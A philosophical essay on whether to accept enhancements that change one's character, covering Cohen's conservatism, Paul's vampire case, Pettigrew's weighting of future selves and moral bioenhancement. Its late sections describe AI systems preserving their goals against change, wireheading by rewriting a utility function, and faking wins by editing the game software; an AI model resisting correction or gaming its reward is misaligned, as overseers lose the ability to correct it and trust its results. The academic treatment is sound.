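Danaher also asks why people couldn't become posthuman in small stages, each closely linked to the one before. Agar answers that sudden dementia is terrifying, but that we should still try to prevent dementia that comes on slowly. He is right that a change isn't good just because it is gradual. But dementia would be bad even if people never lost interest in anyone they loved, because it destroys their abilities.

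Davies offers a closer comparison, in which a young couple who are deeply in love go into politics. They gradually drift apart, until their marriage is only a convenient way of appearing stable to voters, and they come to regard their early love as naive. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it. Their later approval is no more reassuring than that of Parfit's Russian nobleman, who grows comfortable with keeping his land.

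In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes spreading radical enhancement over many generations. Each generation would undergo only moderate enhancement by the standards of its own time, with some improvements made before birth or in early childhood. No individual would experience a radical change, but people would eventually have abilities we would call radically enhanced. Brennan admits that this will disappoint transhumanists, who probably won't live to benefit. The proposal avoids the fear of losing one's character by giving the new abilities to people who have no earlier self to lose. Agar agrees that children born posthuman would not suffer that loss, but thinks some parents would reasonably not want children who regard them as "contemptibly primitive".

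### Keeping a good thing when a better one is available

All these arguments compare the present life with the enhanced one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason to refuse enhancement that doesn't depend on which life is better. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a conservative bias, a preference for keeping an existing valuable thing even when a better replacement is available.

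Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose that Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, then realised that he could use the same material for a statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David*. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, we should still keep *David*, because someone who would make the exchange values *David* only as a container for a certain amount of beauty.

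Cohen calls this kind of value particular value, because a thing has it as the particular thing it is. He distinguishes it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. A woman may keep her wedding dress for its personal value, even if she no longer has any use for it and could afford a better one.

If a self has value of either kind, the woman can refuse enhancement without claiming that human abilities are the best possible. She also has an answer to the reversal test, because making her either much cleverer or much duller would replace something she has reason to keep. Pugh and colleagues note that it doesn't matter that human nature is an accident of evolution. If we had evolved differently, we would have had reason to keep that other nature.

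Cohen himself had enhancement in mind. He imagines a man, much of him already artificial, who surveys his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario" and takes our reaction to show that everyone is conservative to some degree. He also says he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

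The man's story is less persuasive than the statue's. Part of the horror may come from the fear that he won't survive having so much of his brain replaced. We don't find an artificial hip ghastly, so if we stipulate that he survives and still loves the same people and tells the same jokes, it is hard to say what he has lost.

Pugh and colleagues also suspect that much of our reluctance to destroy *David* comes from its history. Suppose Michelangelo has enough material to carve *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes, he thinks of an even better statue, but would have to destroy *Eve* to make it. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, because nobody has had time to become attached to it. A person's character is more like *David* in this respect, since she has usually lived with it for decades.

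But if *David* is special because of its history, we can count that history as part of the statue's value, and then *Eve* may not be better overall. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples don't favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, though it constructs another example that does.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) attributes the conservative reason to our psychological attachments, which are painful to sever. This account fits the wedding dress example well, but it gives the woman a weaker reason to refuse an enhancement that would also remove her attachments, since she would no longer feel the pain of losing them, though her husband still would.

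### How much the conservative bias rules out

Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view doesn't support a sweeping objection to enhancement. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, and thought justice always does. If people suffer unfairly because they were born with less talent, his own egalitarian principles seem to favour enhancing them. Even then, he thought we should regret what we lose. For example, a family may be right to have their old dog put down when she is blind and in pain, but wrong to feel that a new puppy makes up for losing her.

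The bias can also favour enhancement. People normally lose memory, hearing and strength as they age, and they can't keep them without technology that goes beyond ordinary medicine. Pugh and colleagues compare using such technology to replacing the worn stonework of an old building. They also imagine Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He loses a trait that Cohen might want to preserve in humanity as a whole, but he does so to save his marriage, which he values much more.

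Davies reaches a similar conclusion about life extension. Agar worried that people with centuries to lose would be too afraid of accidents even to drive to the cinema, and that their relationships would suffer. Davies replies that they would still love their partners and so have a motive to go. Radical cognitive enhancement is more worrying because it could remove that love, and with it any wish to repair the relationship.

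Pugh and colleagues distinguish replacing something valuable, which is often disloyal, from improving it, which can be a sign of loyalty. A man who leaves his wife for someone wittier shows that he valued her only for qualities that other people can have more of. But it isn't disloyal of Charlotte to hope that Charles will become less envious, and parents who accept their daughter completely still send her to school.

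### Preferring the life one has

*Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1979) begins with Leibniz's answer to a man who complains that God didn't give him more strength to resist temptation. Leibniz says that if God had done so, "you would not be you". As Pugh and colleagues report, Adams argues that someone with a good life has reason to prefer it to a better one that would be "too thoroughly different" in its projects, friendships and attachments. A nurse who loves her children need not wish that she had become a famous surgeon and never met their father. She can be glad that she didn't, even if she admits that the surgeon's life would have been better.

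Adams's argument gives a good reason not to regret one's past, but it applies less clearly to the future. Enhancement would not undo the nurse's marriage or her children's births. It would threaten these relationships only if it changed her so much that she stopped caring about her family. If it did, her enhanced self could use the same argument to justify preferring the life she had by then. So the argument can make it reasonable for the nurse to refuse enhancement, but it doesn't show that another nurse would be wrong to accept it.

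It also doesn't follow that she should keep her faults. In *Love and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (2006) observes that much of what we prize in the people we love would not exist without terrible events in the past, and recommends a kind of ambivalence about those events. A woman might feel the same about a long illness that taught her patience, valuing what it gave her without wanting to stay ill.

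### Whether a self is more like a statue or a garden

Cohen's bias has different implications depending on whether a self is valuable in the way a statue is or in the way a garden is. Curators may clean *David* and repair a crack, but because the statue is finished, anyone who tried to improve its nose would be damaging it. A garden is never finished, and a gardener can keep it only by pruning, weeding and replacing what dies, because brambles would take over within a few years if she stopped. After fifty years, few of the original plants may be left.

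If a self were like a statue, each enhancement would count as a replacement. Suppose the woman will accept a replacement for her present self only if it is at least 50% better. The clinic offers her three enhancements in turn, each of which would make her 20% better than she was before it. She refuses the first, and would refuse the others for the same reason. Yet the three together would make her about 73% better, so she should accept them if the clinic offers them all at once. The bias would then favour one sudden, large change over several small ones, and almost everyone who worries about losing their character thinks the opposite.

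The garden analogy fits this preference better, because most small changes to a garden are part of looking after it and don't replace it. It also fits what happens to people who try to stay the same. Parkinson's patients change whether or not they have surgery, and anyone who never makes new friends will eventually have none left. Someone who tries to preserve herself by refusing every change is therefore likely to fail.

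But people can also destroy a garden by improving it. If a developer bulldozes a cottage garden and lays out a much grander one, he hasn't preserved the original, even though there is still a garden there. Cohen similarly wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues say the college could install electricity in a week without losing its identity, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil it however slowly the builders worked. They call the acceptable kind of change "organic", meaning roughly that it continues a thing's form, function and history, and admit that the idea is hard to make precise.

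A garden may also contain a few irreplaceable things. A woman might happily dig up her lawn but refuse to exchange the oak her grandfather planted for a finer one. Her skill at arithmetic is probably like the lawn, so she would lose nothing she cares about if a brain implant improved it. Her love for her son is like the oak, so the conservative bias gives her a strong reason to refuse an enhancement that would remove it, but little reason to refuse one that would leave it in place.

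Agar's best point is that the gardener herself may change. An enhanced woman could have the oak cut down because she no longer sees what was special about it, even if the clinic never directly altered her love for her grandfather. In deciding whether to refuse, she should therefore give more weight to what she would still care about than to how clever she would become. Nobody can tell her yet what she would care about, but she could learn something by starting with modest enhancements that help her keep what she has, such as a better memory for her family's stories, and then waiting ten years before going further. She may not mind if she has begun to find her husband dull by then, but it would be some evidence that Agar was right.

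## Choosing to become someone with different preferences

Someone who begins with a modest enhancement and waits ten years can still stop there. L. A. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines an offer that doesn't allow this. A woman has one chance to become a vampire, and would gain immortality, speed and strength. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell her it is fabulous and she should do it too. When she asks for details, they reply that no human can understand what it is like.

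A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person what something is like when she could not have found out any other way, and it also changes her core preferences, her goals or how she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives having a first child, gaining a sense and religious conversion as everyday candidates. Either change can happen without the other. Someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time learns something new, but judges it by the tastes she already had. A man who has twice converted and twice lost his faith already knows what belief is like, but converting again would still change what he wants.

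The woman therefore faces two obstacles. She doesn't know what a vampire's life is like, and she doesn't know whether to base her choice on her current preferences or the ones she would have as a vampire.

### Not knowing what the new life is like

Under standard decision theory, someone deciding whether to become a person with different preferences should choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that they can't do this, because they can't put a value on a life without knowing what it is like to live it. The argument resembles Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room. Mary can learn all the physics of colour, but she won't know what red looks like until she sees it.

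Many philosophers think people can know more than this in advance. Someone who helped to bring up a much younger brother has some idea of what being a parent is like, and a good imagination may add to it. These replies work better for parenthood than for Paul's example of becoming a vampire, because nobody has comparable experience of being a vampire.

Another reply is that she can know a life is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because others had a good experience isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that an authentic choice requires her to assign the value herself. That may be true, but people often see a film because their friends loved it, and doing so doesn't seem inauthentic.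 Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, disagrees with Paul mainly about how much evidence from other people should guide such a choice.

Sarah Moss points out a difficulty in using that evidence. Suppose half of all mothers describe giving birth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, the woman considering becoming a vampire may have some trait that makes people unhappy as vampires. But if all vampires are happy, whatever they were like as humans, then every group she might belong to is happy. Unanimous reports are therefore good evidence that she would enjoy being a vampire, but much worse evidence that she should become one.

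### Why every vampire approves

A person who looks into the mystery box judges what she sees by tastes she already had, but the vampires judge their lives by tastes they acquired when they turned. If turning makes people love being vampires, they will recommend it whether or not it was a good idea.

Suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that a vampire's life is better by standards she could now accept. If it is better, 99% of vampires will recommend it, and if it is worse, 95% still will, because turning has changed what they like. One recommendation therefore raises her confidence that it is better from 50% to only about 51%. If turning didn't change people's tastes, so that only 20% recommended a worse life, the same recommendation would raise it to 83%. Asking more vampires helps less than she might expect, because the same process has shaped all their answers. But a single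 vampire who regretted turning would lower her confidence from 50% to 17%, because complaints are rare among people whose tastes have changed to suit their lives.

Some of what the vampires say doesn't depend on their new tastes. She can ask whether they still visit their mothers, or whether they have finished the books they were writing. Their approval is more persuasive if the change gave them something they already had reason to want, as with Sharon's later gratitude for the end of her depression.

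Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a more disturbing case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk, but she will have a different child. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. That future gladness would be a terrible reason to conceive now. Pettigrew argues that since she would be equally glad either way, her present preference for a healthy child should decide the matter.

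Governments face a similar problem with nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses the objection that a nudge may change someone's values, so she approves of it afterwards only because it changed them. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) add that the test may have no single answer, since people might be happy with their choices either way.

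The same doubt applies to people who refuse. If the woman stays human and is glad of it at fifty, her gladness may come from twenty more years of enjoying human pleasures, so it would be no better as evidence than the vampires' enthusiasm.

### Two standards and no common winner

The table gives invented values for the two lives, judged first by the woman's present preferences and then by the preferences she would have as a vampire.

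| Whose preferences | Staying human | Becoming a vampire |
|---|---|---|
| Hers now | 10 | 4 |
| Hers as a vampire | 3 | 12 |

Her present preferences favor staying human, but the preferences she would have as a vampire favor becoming one. More information wouldn't help, because the two sets of preferences could favor different choices even if she knew exactly what each life was like.

She might ignore the 4 and the 3 and compare how good each life would seem to the person living it, in which case turning wins by 12 to 10. This is at least more sensible than asking whether she will be glad she turned, which compares the 12 with the 3 and only shows that a vampire wouldn't want to be human again. Pettigrew illustrates the difference with two set menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you are served the sorbet. With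 the second, you take a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you are served the ice cream. You should obviously choose the first menu, even though you will then wish you were eating ice cream. If you chose the second, you would hate the ice cream, though you would be glad it wasn't sorbet.

In the dessert case, loving one is clearly better than hating the other. Comparing the 12 with the 10 is harder because it assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale. Utilities are like temperatures, which we can give equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Halving both numbers in the vampire's row gives 1.5 and 6, which represent exactly the same preferences, but now staying human has the higher utility, 10 to 6. Pettigrew proposes ways to put different selves on one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any such method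 succeeds is an open question, though people widely agree that we need one if future preferences are to count.

### Choosing without a fixed standard

Some philosophers conclude that decision theory doesn't apply here. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), compares it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. A big decision, in her sense, transforms the beliefs and desires at the core of a person and can't be undone. Ullmann-Margalit says that a different person emerges from such a decision, but by this she means a change of "personality identity", so someone who dreads the decision fears losing their character.

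Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

In her view, people can still act reasonably when they can't choose rationally. They can make the change less abrupt and leave themselves a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This gives the woman a reason to be wary of the vampires, who offer no trial period and no return. But she has only one chance to become a vampire, so refusing is just as final.

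In *Transformative Choices*, Chang denies that cases like Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's raise any special difficulty for standard views of rational choice, and is more interested in choices that transform us because we make them. When a person's other reasons don't settle what to do, she can put her will behind one option and so give herself a reason to take it. Two people with the same evidence and tastes could then rationally choose differently, and the one who stayed human would have made herself someone for whom staying human is right.

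Paul herself proposes that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what being a vampire is like and who she would become, since she can't know whether she would like it. If she wants to make that discovery, she can rationally and authentically accept, and if she doesn't, she can just as rationally refuse. She can therefore refuse without claiming that human life is better.

A desire for discovery seems an inadequate reason for many of these choices. It would be a poor reason to have a child, for example, because it leaves out the child. Agnes Callard adds that it gives no way to rank one discovery above another. Becoming a vampire, becoming a nun and going to prison would all be revelations.

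Callard prefers an account based on aspiration, in which people work towards values they don't yet fully grasp. Someone who takes up wine tasting can't yet perceive what makes a great wine great. She has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of it, but that is enough to give her a provisional reason to keep practising. Callard thinks parenthood is often like this too, because people spend years thinking about it and learning what they can before they have a child.

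Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, seems to be an aspirant. He values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, and he expects to if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who he thinks strikes the right balance. His present and future preferences differ about jokes, but both favor his becoming more like Gail. If he is later pleased with the result, his approval isn't merely a product of the change, because he wanted the change before it happened.

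Nobody can acquire a vampire's tastes gradually over several years. If the woman feels no pull towards the vampires' values, aspiration gives her no reason to accept. But her lack of interest isn't evidence that those values are worthless. A man who has never heard music may be missing a great deal, even though he has no wish to become a better listener.

### Weighting earlier and later selves

Pettigrew wants to keep decision theory and count the values of all of a person's selves. He had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parents often come to value time with their children above time with their friends. He suggests thinking of a person as a corporation, with the present self as its chief executive. The executive should use her own beliefs, since they already take account of her evidence, but should average the values of her past, present and future selves,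 giving each some weight.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But studies have found that police training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably grow to like it. Pettigrew assigns police work a value of 2 by her past and present preferences and 18 by her future ones, and conservation a value of 6 by all of them. If *w* is the weight she gives her future preferences, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*. This equals 6 when *w* is 25%, so she should choose conservation if *w* is lower and the police if it is higher.

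If she gave equal weight to one past, one present and one future self, the police job would be worth about 7.3 and would be the better choice. Pettigrew thinks equal weights often give terrible advice. Suppose an activist values life in her oppressive society at 2 and could achieve a slightly freer one worth 6. Under equal weights, she should instead learn to love the oppression, provided she could come to value it at more than 14. Even in milder cases, we tend to accuse people of selling out when they change their values for an easier life. Erler gives the example of rock bands that soften their image at a record company's request, and argues that objections based on authenticity can be legitimate in particular cases, though not against enhancement in general.

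Pettigrew's solution is to give less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from our own. Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will want to keep it for his children. An attractive consequence of Pettigrew's solution is that the older Fernando's preference wouldn't prevail just by being stronger, because a more extreme preference would be further from the younger Fernando's own and would count for less. Similarly, the vampires' ecstasy wouldn't be enough by itself to justify becoming one.

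By the values in the table, turning is worth 4(1 − *w*) + 12*w* to the woman, if we leave out her past selves. This exceeds 10 only if her vampire selves have more than 75% of the weight. Since their values are so unlike hers, she seems to have a strong case for refusing.

But an immortal has many future selves. If each year as a vampire had 1% of the weight of her present self, 300 years would have three times her present self's weight, or 75% of the total. If she would live longer than that, she should turn. If the weight of each successive year also fell by 5%, the vampire years could never have more than about 17% of the total, however long she lived, and she should refuse. The answer depends almost entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no formula, so someone already determined to refuse could easily find weights that support refusing.

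Pettigrew also admits that his method can give different results for the same choice depending on how much detail we use to describe the outcomes, and he suggests that one level of description must be the right one. Paul has a deeper objection, which is that Pettigrew treats our future selves like third parties when they ought to be fully part of us. The woman may feel that the vampire would indeed be a third party. If so, she needs a reason to give the vampire any weight at all, and taking an average can't provide that reason.

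### Consenting to a change one cannot foresee

Bioethicists who worry about enhancement often say that some traits are too close to a person's core to alter. DeGrazia examines seven candidates: psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender, and being *Homo sapiens*. He finds no good argument that it would be wrong to change any of them significantly for the sake of an important life goal, as long as the person autonomously agrees. Psychotherapists help anxious people become more confident, and we usually applaud someone who tries to become less cynical.

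DeGrazia doesn't claim that every such change is acceptable. He says he doesn't know how to decide whether ageing is inviolable, though he sees no objection to slowing it down. He also leaves open whether it would be wrong to alter a core trait for a frivolous reason, for example by having brain surgery to become less intelligent because it would be funny.

In *Identification with Change*, Krag (2023) interprets DeGrazia as holding that no core trait is inviolable if the person autonomously identifies with the change. Krag then uses Paul's work to argue that, for some transformations, such identification is unlikely at best. It is hard to see how the woman could identify with becoming a vampire if she has no idea what being one is like. Krag concludes that many of these core traits are inviolable in practice, if not in principle.

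DeGrazia could reply that she will identify with being a vampire as soon as she becomes one. But that identification would be a product of the change, just like the vampires' recommendations, so it can't show that she chose autonomously.

A better reply is that people can identify with a change without knowing everything it will be like. One of DeGrazia's characters, Chris, has had years of psychotherapy and wants an antidepressant to make him more outgoing and less suspicious of others' motives. He has watched confident people all his life and has probably felt confident at times himself. Callard's aspirants know less than Chris does about what they will become, and they still seem to be acting for themselves. Krag's objection is much stronger against the vampires' offer than against Chris's antidepressant.

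"Inviolable" seems too strong even for the vampires. If people could never legitimately make a change without knowing what it would be like, first-time parents would be acting illegitimately, and hardly anyone believes that. But the woman's consent would be less informed than usual because of her ignorance, which gives her a reason to be careful. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences imply for autonomy.

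Someone who refuses self-modification knows the traits she would be keeping, so in one respect it is easier for her to refuse autonomously than to accept autonomously. But she doesn't understand the alternative, so her refusal is also only partly informed.

### Refusing on behalf of later selves

If neither set of preferences has authority over the other, the woman makes no mistake by refusing. She can agree with the vampires that she would love being one of them and still say no. But accepting would also be permissible on the same grounds.

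She might argue for a stronger conclusion by saying that she has to decide by some preferences and her present ones are the only ones she has. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out nearly every change of values, including some that people are right to want. Giang could still become less serious because he already wishes to, but a man without that wish could never have a reason to listen to Gail.

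Refusing also imposes a choice on her later selves, so she can't defend it by saying that it imposes nothing on anyone else. If she turns the vampires down at thirty, she decides for the woman she will be at eighty, who may have arthritis, a different view of death and no second chance. That woman's preferences could differ from her current ones almost as much as a vampire's would. The older woman might value the rest of her human life at 3 and the life she could have had as a vampire at 9, and she would have good reason to complain that nobody had consulted her.

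This objection shows that refusal isn't a neutral default, but refusal can still be reasonable. She has to consider how her human selves are likely to feel as well as how much she dislikes the idea of turning. If she expects to be about as content at eighty as a vampire would be, her present preference can break the tie, as it does for Deborah, and she has more reason to refuse than to accept. Another woman with the same prospects who had always longed to see the twenty-fifth century would have more reason to accept.

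If human old age looks much worse than a vampire's life, a mild distaste for blood isn't enough to justify refusing to become a vampire. The woman would need to name something she values that the vampires have lost, and explain why it is worth keeping. She can also get better evidence about old age than about becoming a vampire. Many old people once feared that age would change them, and unlike the vampires, quite a few of them will tell her they dislike the result.

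## Changing one's moral motives or final goals

A change in someone's moral motives affects other people, who may have good reason to welcome or dread it, whatever it does to the person's identity. By contrast, the woman who regrets becoming a vampire in the thought experiment has mostly harmed herself, since its vampires drink only the blood of farmed animals.

### A pill for a man with bad motives

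Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, imagines that Smith could take a pill to weaken some of his emotions. Douglas's examples are an aversion to certain racial groups and an impulse to violence after mild provocation. These interfere with sympathy and clear reasoning, so almost any moral theory would count weakening them as an improvement. Smith can reasonably expect the pill to leave him with morally better motives overall, and without it some of his motives will be positively bad. The pill has no side effects, and if he takes it, he will do so freely and for the best possible reasons.

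Douglas grants that the pill might change some of Smith's most fundamental traits, including ones central to how he sees himself, though Smith would still be the same individual. But Douglas argues that we have reason to preserve fundamental traits only if they have some positive value. Smith's aversion may have a little value if he enjoys it, but it may have none.

Cohen would keep some of our envy because it belongs to the creatures we cherish, but that reasoning is hard to extend to racial hatred. Smith could have a better reason to hesitate if his wife and all his friends share the hatred. After taking the pill, he would find their conversation unbearable, and they would probably drop him. These losses give him a prudential reason to refuse, but his neighbours' interest in not being hated or attacked seems to outweigh it.

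Another objection is that Smith would lose the freedom to act on bad motives. Douglas replies that the pill makes Smith freer because it suppresses a brute mechanism that interferes with his true self. This description fits if Smith regrets his temper, but less well if he has built a political career on his hatred and considers it the best thing about him. Such a man, however, is unlikely to take the pill for good reasons.

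Bad motives can also be useful. Douglas describes two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch. Jim is selfish and can see Jack's motives. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim does better by keeping to the limit (a payoff of 5 rather than 1), because he also cares about future stocks. If Jack is sure to keep to the limit, Jim does better by overfishing (11 rather than 10). Improving Jack's motives would therefore make Jim behave worse. But Douglas also constructs a pair for whom the effect is reversed, so Smith has no general reason to expect that becoming morally better will make other people behave worse.

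A real Smith could not count on the pill having no side effects. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 publications and found remarkably little discussion of safety, including the risk of identity changes. A drug that calmed Smith's temper might also stop him from stepping in when he sees someone attacked. If he fears losing himself, he should ask what the drug would weaken besides his temper.

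### Why Gandhi refuses

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill would do and doesn't want to kill people, so he will probably refuse it. In a version by erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the pill makes murder seem acceptable but leaves his other values alone. Gandhi still refuses, because he doesn't want his future self to do things that he now finds wrong.

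Gandhi needs no theory of identity to refuse a pill that would make him a murderer. He would also try to stop a stranger from taking it, because people would be killed. He would probably rather die than take it himself, so he isn't refusing out of fear of not surviving. The murderer he would become might be delighted with the change, but his victims would still be dead. Even on Pettigrew's method of weighting future selves, that delight would count for little, since the murderer's values are so far from Gandhi's.

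We can test whether Gandhi also fears for himself by removing the danger to others. Suppose he would spend the rest of his life alone on an island, where he could never hurt anyone. Many people would still recoil from the pill. Their remaining reluctance looks much more like a fear of losing one's character, and it is surely weaker than their horror at the original offer.

The same values could occasionally favour taking the pill. In a case erratio raises, only Gandhi can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. Gandhi may have reason to take the pill and kill the researcher if he cares about how many people die, but not if he is committed to never killing anyone himself.

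### The young Russian's document

Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who expects to become conservative as he ages. The nobleman signs a document that will automatically give his land to the peasants, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He says his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

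This sounds like a fear of not surviving, but it also has a practical purpose. The person we make a promise to can normally release us from it. If the man the landowner's wife made her promise to no longer exists, nobody can release her, including the middle-aged landowner. But she has a simpler reason to keep her promise, even if she doesn't believe she is a widow. The promise was meant to bind her husband after he changed his mind, so it would be useless if he could then cancel it. Similarly, a gambler who gives his wife his bank cards doesn't want her to return them when he asks for them so he can gamble.

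Loyalty to an ideal and fear for oneself usually favour the same choice, but not always. Suppose a rich uncle offers to give the peasants twice as much land if the young man will let his socialism fade. If he cares only about the peasants, he should accept. If he refuses, he must also want to remain a man who holds these ideals. That wish is nothing to be ashamed of, but the peasants would be right to complain that he had put his own character before their welfare.

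The difference also affects what would justify Gandhi's refusal. If he fears for himself, he has a prudential reason to refuse, and its strength depends on how much he would lose. If he refuses out of loyalty to his ideals, his reason is only as good as those ideals. A torturer offered a pill that would make him compassionate could refuse it by the same reasoning, since compassion would make him stop torturing people. Refusing would serve his aims, but he would have no good reason to have those aims.

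### Goal preservation

Gandhi's reasoning seems to apply to almost any final goal, meaning anything that an agent wants for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Bostrom makes the same argument and adds that an artificial agent may care more about its goals than about its own survival. Such an agent could accept being deleted as long as a copy with the same goals carried on. Humans are different because most of us also value survival for its own sake.

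In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically when this argument holds. In their example, a program plays chess by typing commands and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, equals that reward. The program then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

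Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose good play earns 0.6 a move, careless play earns 0.1, and each later move counts for 10% less than the one before. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The table uses these invented figures to show how three kinds of agent would compare the options.

| Agent | How it expects to play after the switch | Goal it uses to score the future | Keep the goal | Switch |
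|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Makes no difference | The one it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | As well as before | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Carelessly | The present one | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it would care only about staying on to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing its goal would affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and could ruin its play by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone.

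Bill Hibbard had already proved that an agent can behave optimally without ever modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it will still act optimally by its original goal after any change it makes to itself. The proof considers each step in turn. If a change would make the agent act worse in some situation it might meet, making that change has a lower expected value than taking the same action without it, so an optimal agent won't make the change. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which could prevent useful changes as well as dangerous ones.

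### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do. Gandhi knows this because it is stipulated in his story, but Sharon and the Parkinson's patients don't. The proof also assumes that the goal concerns only the world outside the agent and that the agent's internal changes don't affect what it observes. The model ignores the possibility that someone else might change the agent, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic chess program won't alter its goal, but it might alter the chessboard software to report a win after every move.

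When the theorem is applied to people, its most important assumption is that the agent judges the future by its present goal. The hedonistic agent doesn't do this, but it makes no mistake by its own standard. It resembles someone who chooses between being human and being a vampire by asking how good each life would seem to the person living it. The theorem doesn't establish whether she should choose that way or by her present preferences. It shows only that if she judges by her present preferences and foresees the consequences, she won't agree to a change that serves those preferences worse.

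A realistic agent would refuse to turn itself into a bad chess player for the same reason that it would refuse to put a bad player in its place. Its refusal doesn't depend on whether the modified program would still be the same agent.

### Doubting one's own values

Protecting one's goals is less attractive if they might be wrong. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI built with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also warn against treating any change as an improvement, since most random changes to our values would be worse than no change.

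Suppose that a woman could adopt the moral views of a teacher she admires, and that either her views or the teacher's are correct, but not both. Giving up correct views would lose her 10 units of value, and replacing mistaken ones would gain her 30. She should make the change unless she is more than 75% confident in her own views. If a friend could instead correct 80% of mistaken views and spoil only 5% of correct ones, she should accept the friend's corrections unless she is more than 98% confident. She should accept a random change that always spoiled correct views and fixed only 5% of mistaken ones only if her confidence were below 13%. So a person who is fairly sure of her values can still have good reason to let someone correct them, provided the correction is much more likely to fix errors than to create them.

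This reasoning requires her to want to have the right values, as well as to promote those she has. If she does, accepting correction is compatible with goal preservation, because it serves an aim she keeps throughout. Smith is in the same position if he already wants to be a better man. Bostrom allows for this exception too, since an agent's final goals can include becoming someone with different goals, such as a more compassionate person. The calculation would not persuade a torturer who does not care whether he is right.

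The young Russian's document protects the peasants from his future greed, but it would also stop him from acting on something he had learned, for instance that moneylenders would take the land from them within a year. He could improve it by asking his wife to consent to a different arrangement only if the peasants themselves wanted one. His later self could then correct his younger self about what would help them, without being able to decide that helping them didn't matter.

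### A million dollars a pill

Gandhi might become a murderer by accepting changes that each look harmless. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and save lives, and a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is very unlikely to hurt anyone. So he accepts, and then someone makes him the same offer again.

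Gandhi might sensibly decide to stop after five pills. But by the time he decides about the sixth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he doesn't mind going down to 90%. If each version of Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5% more murderous, he will end up killing people.

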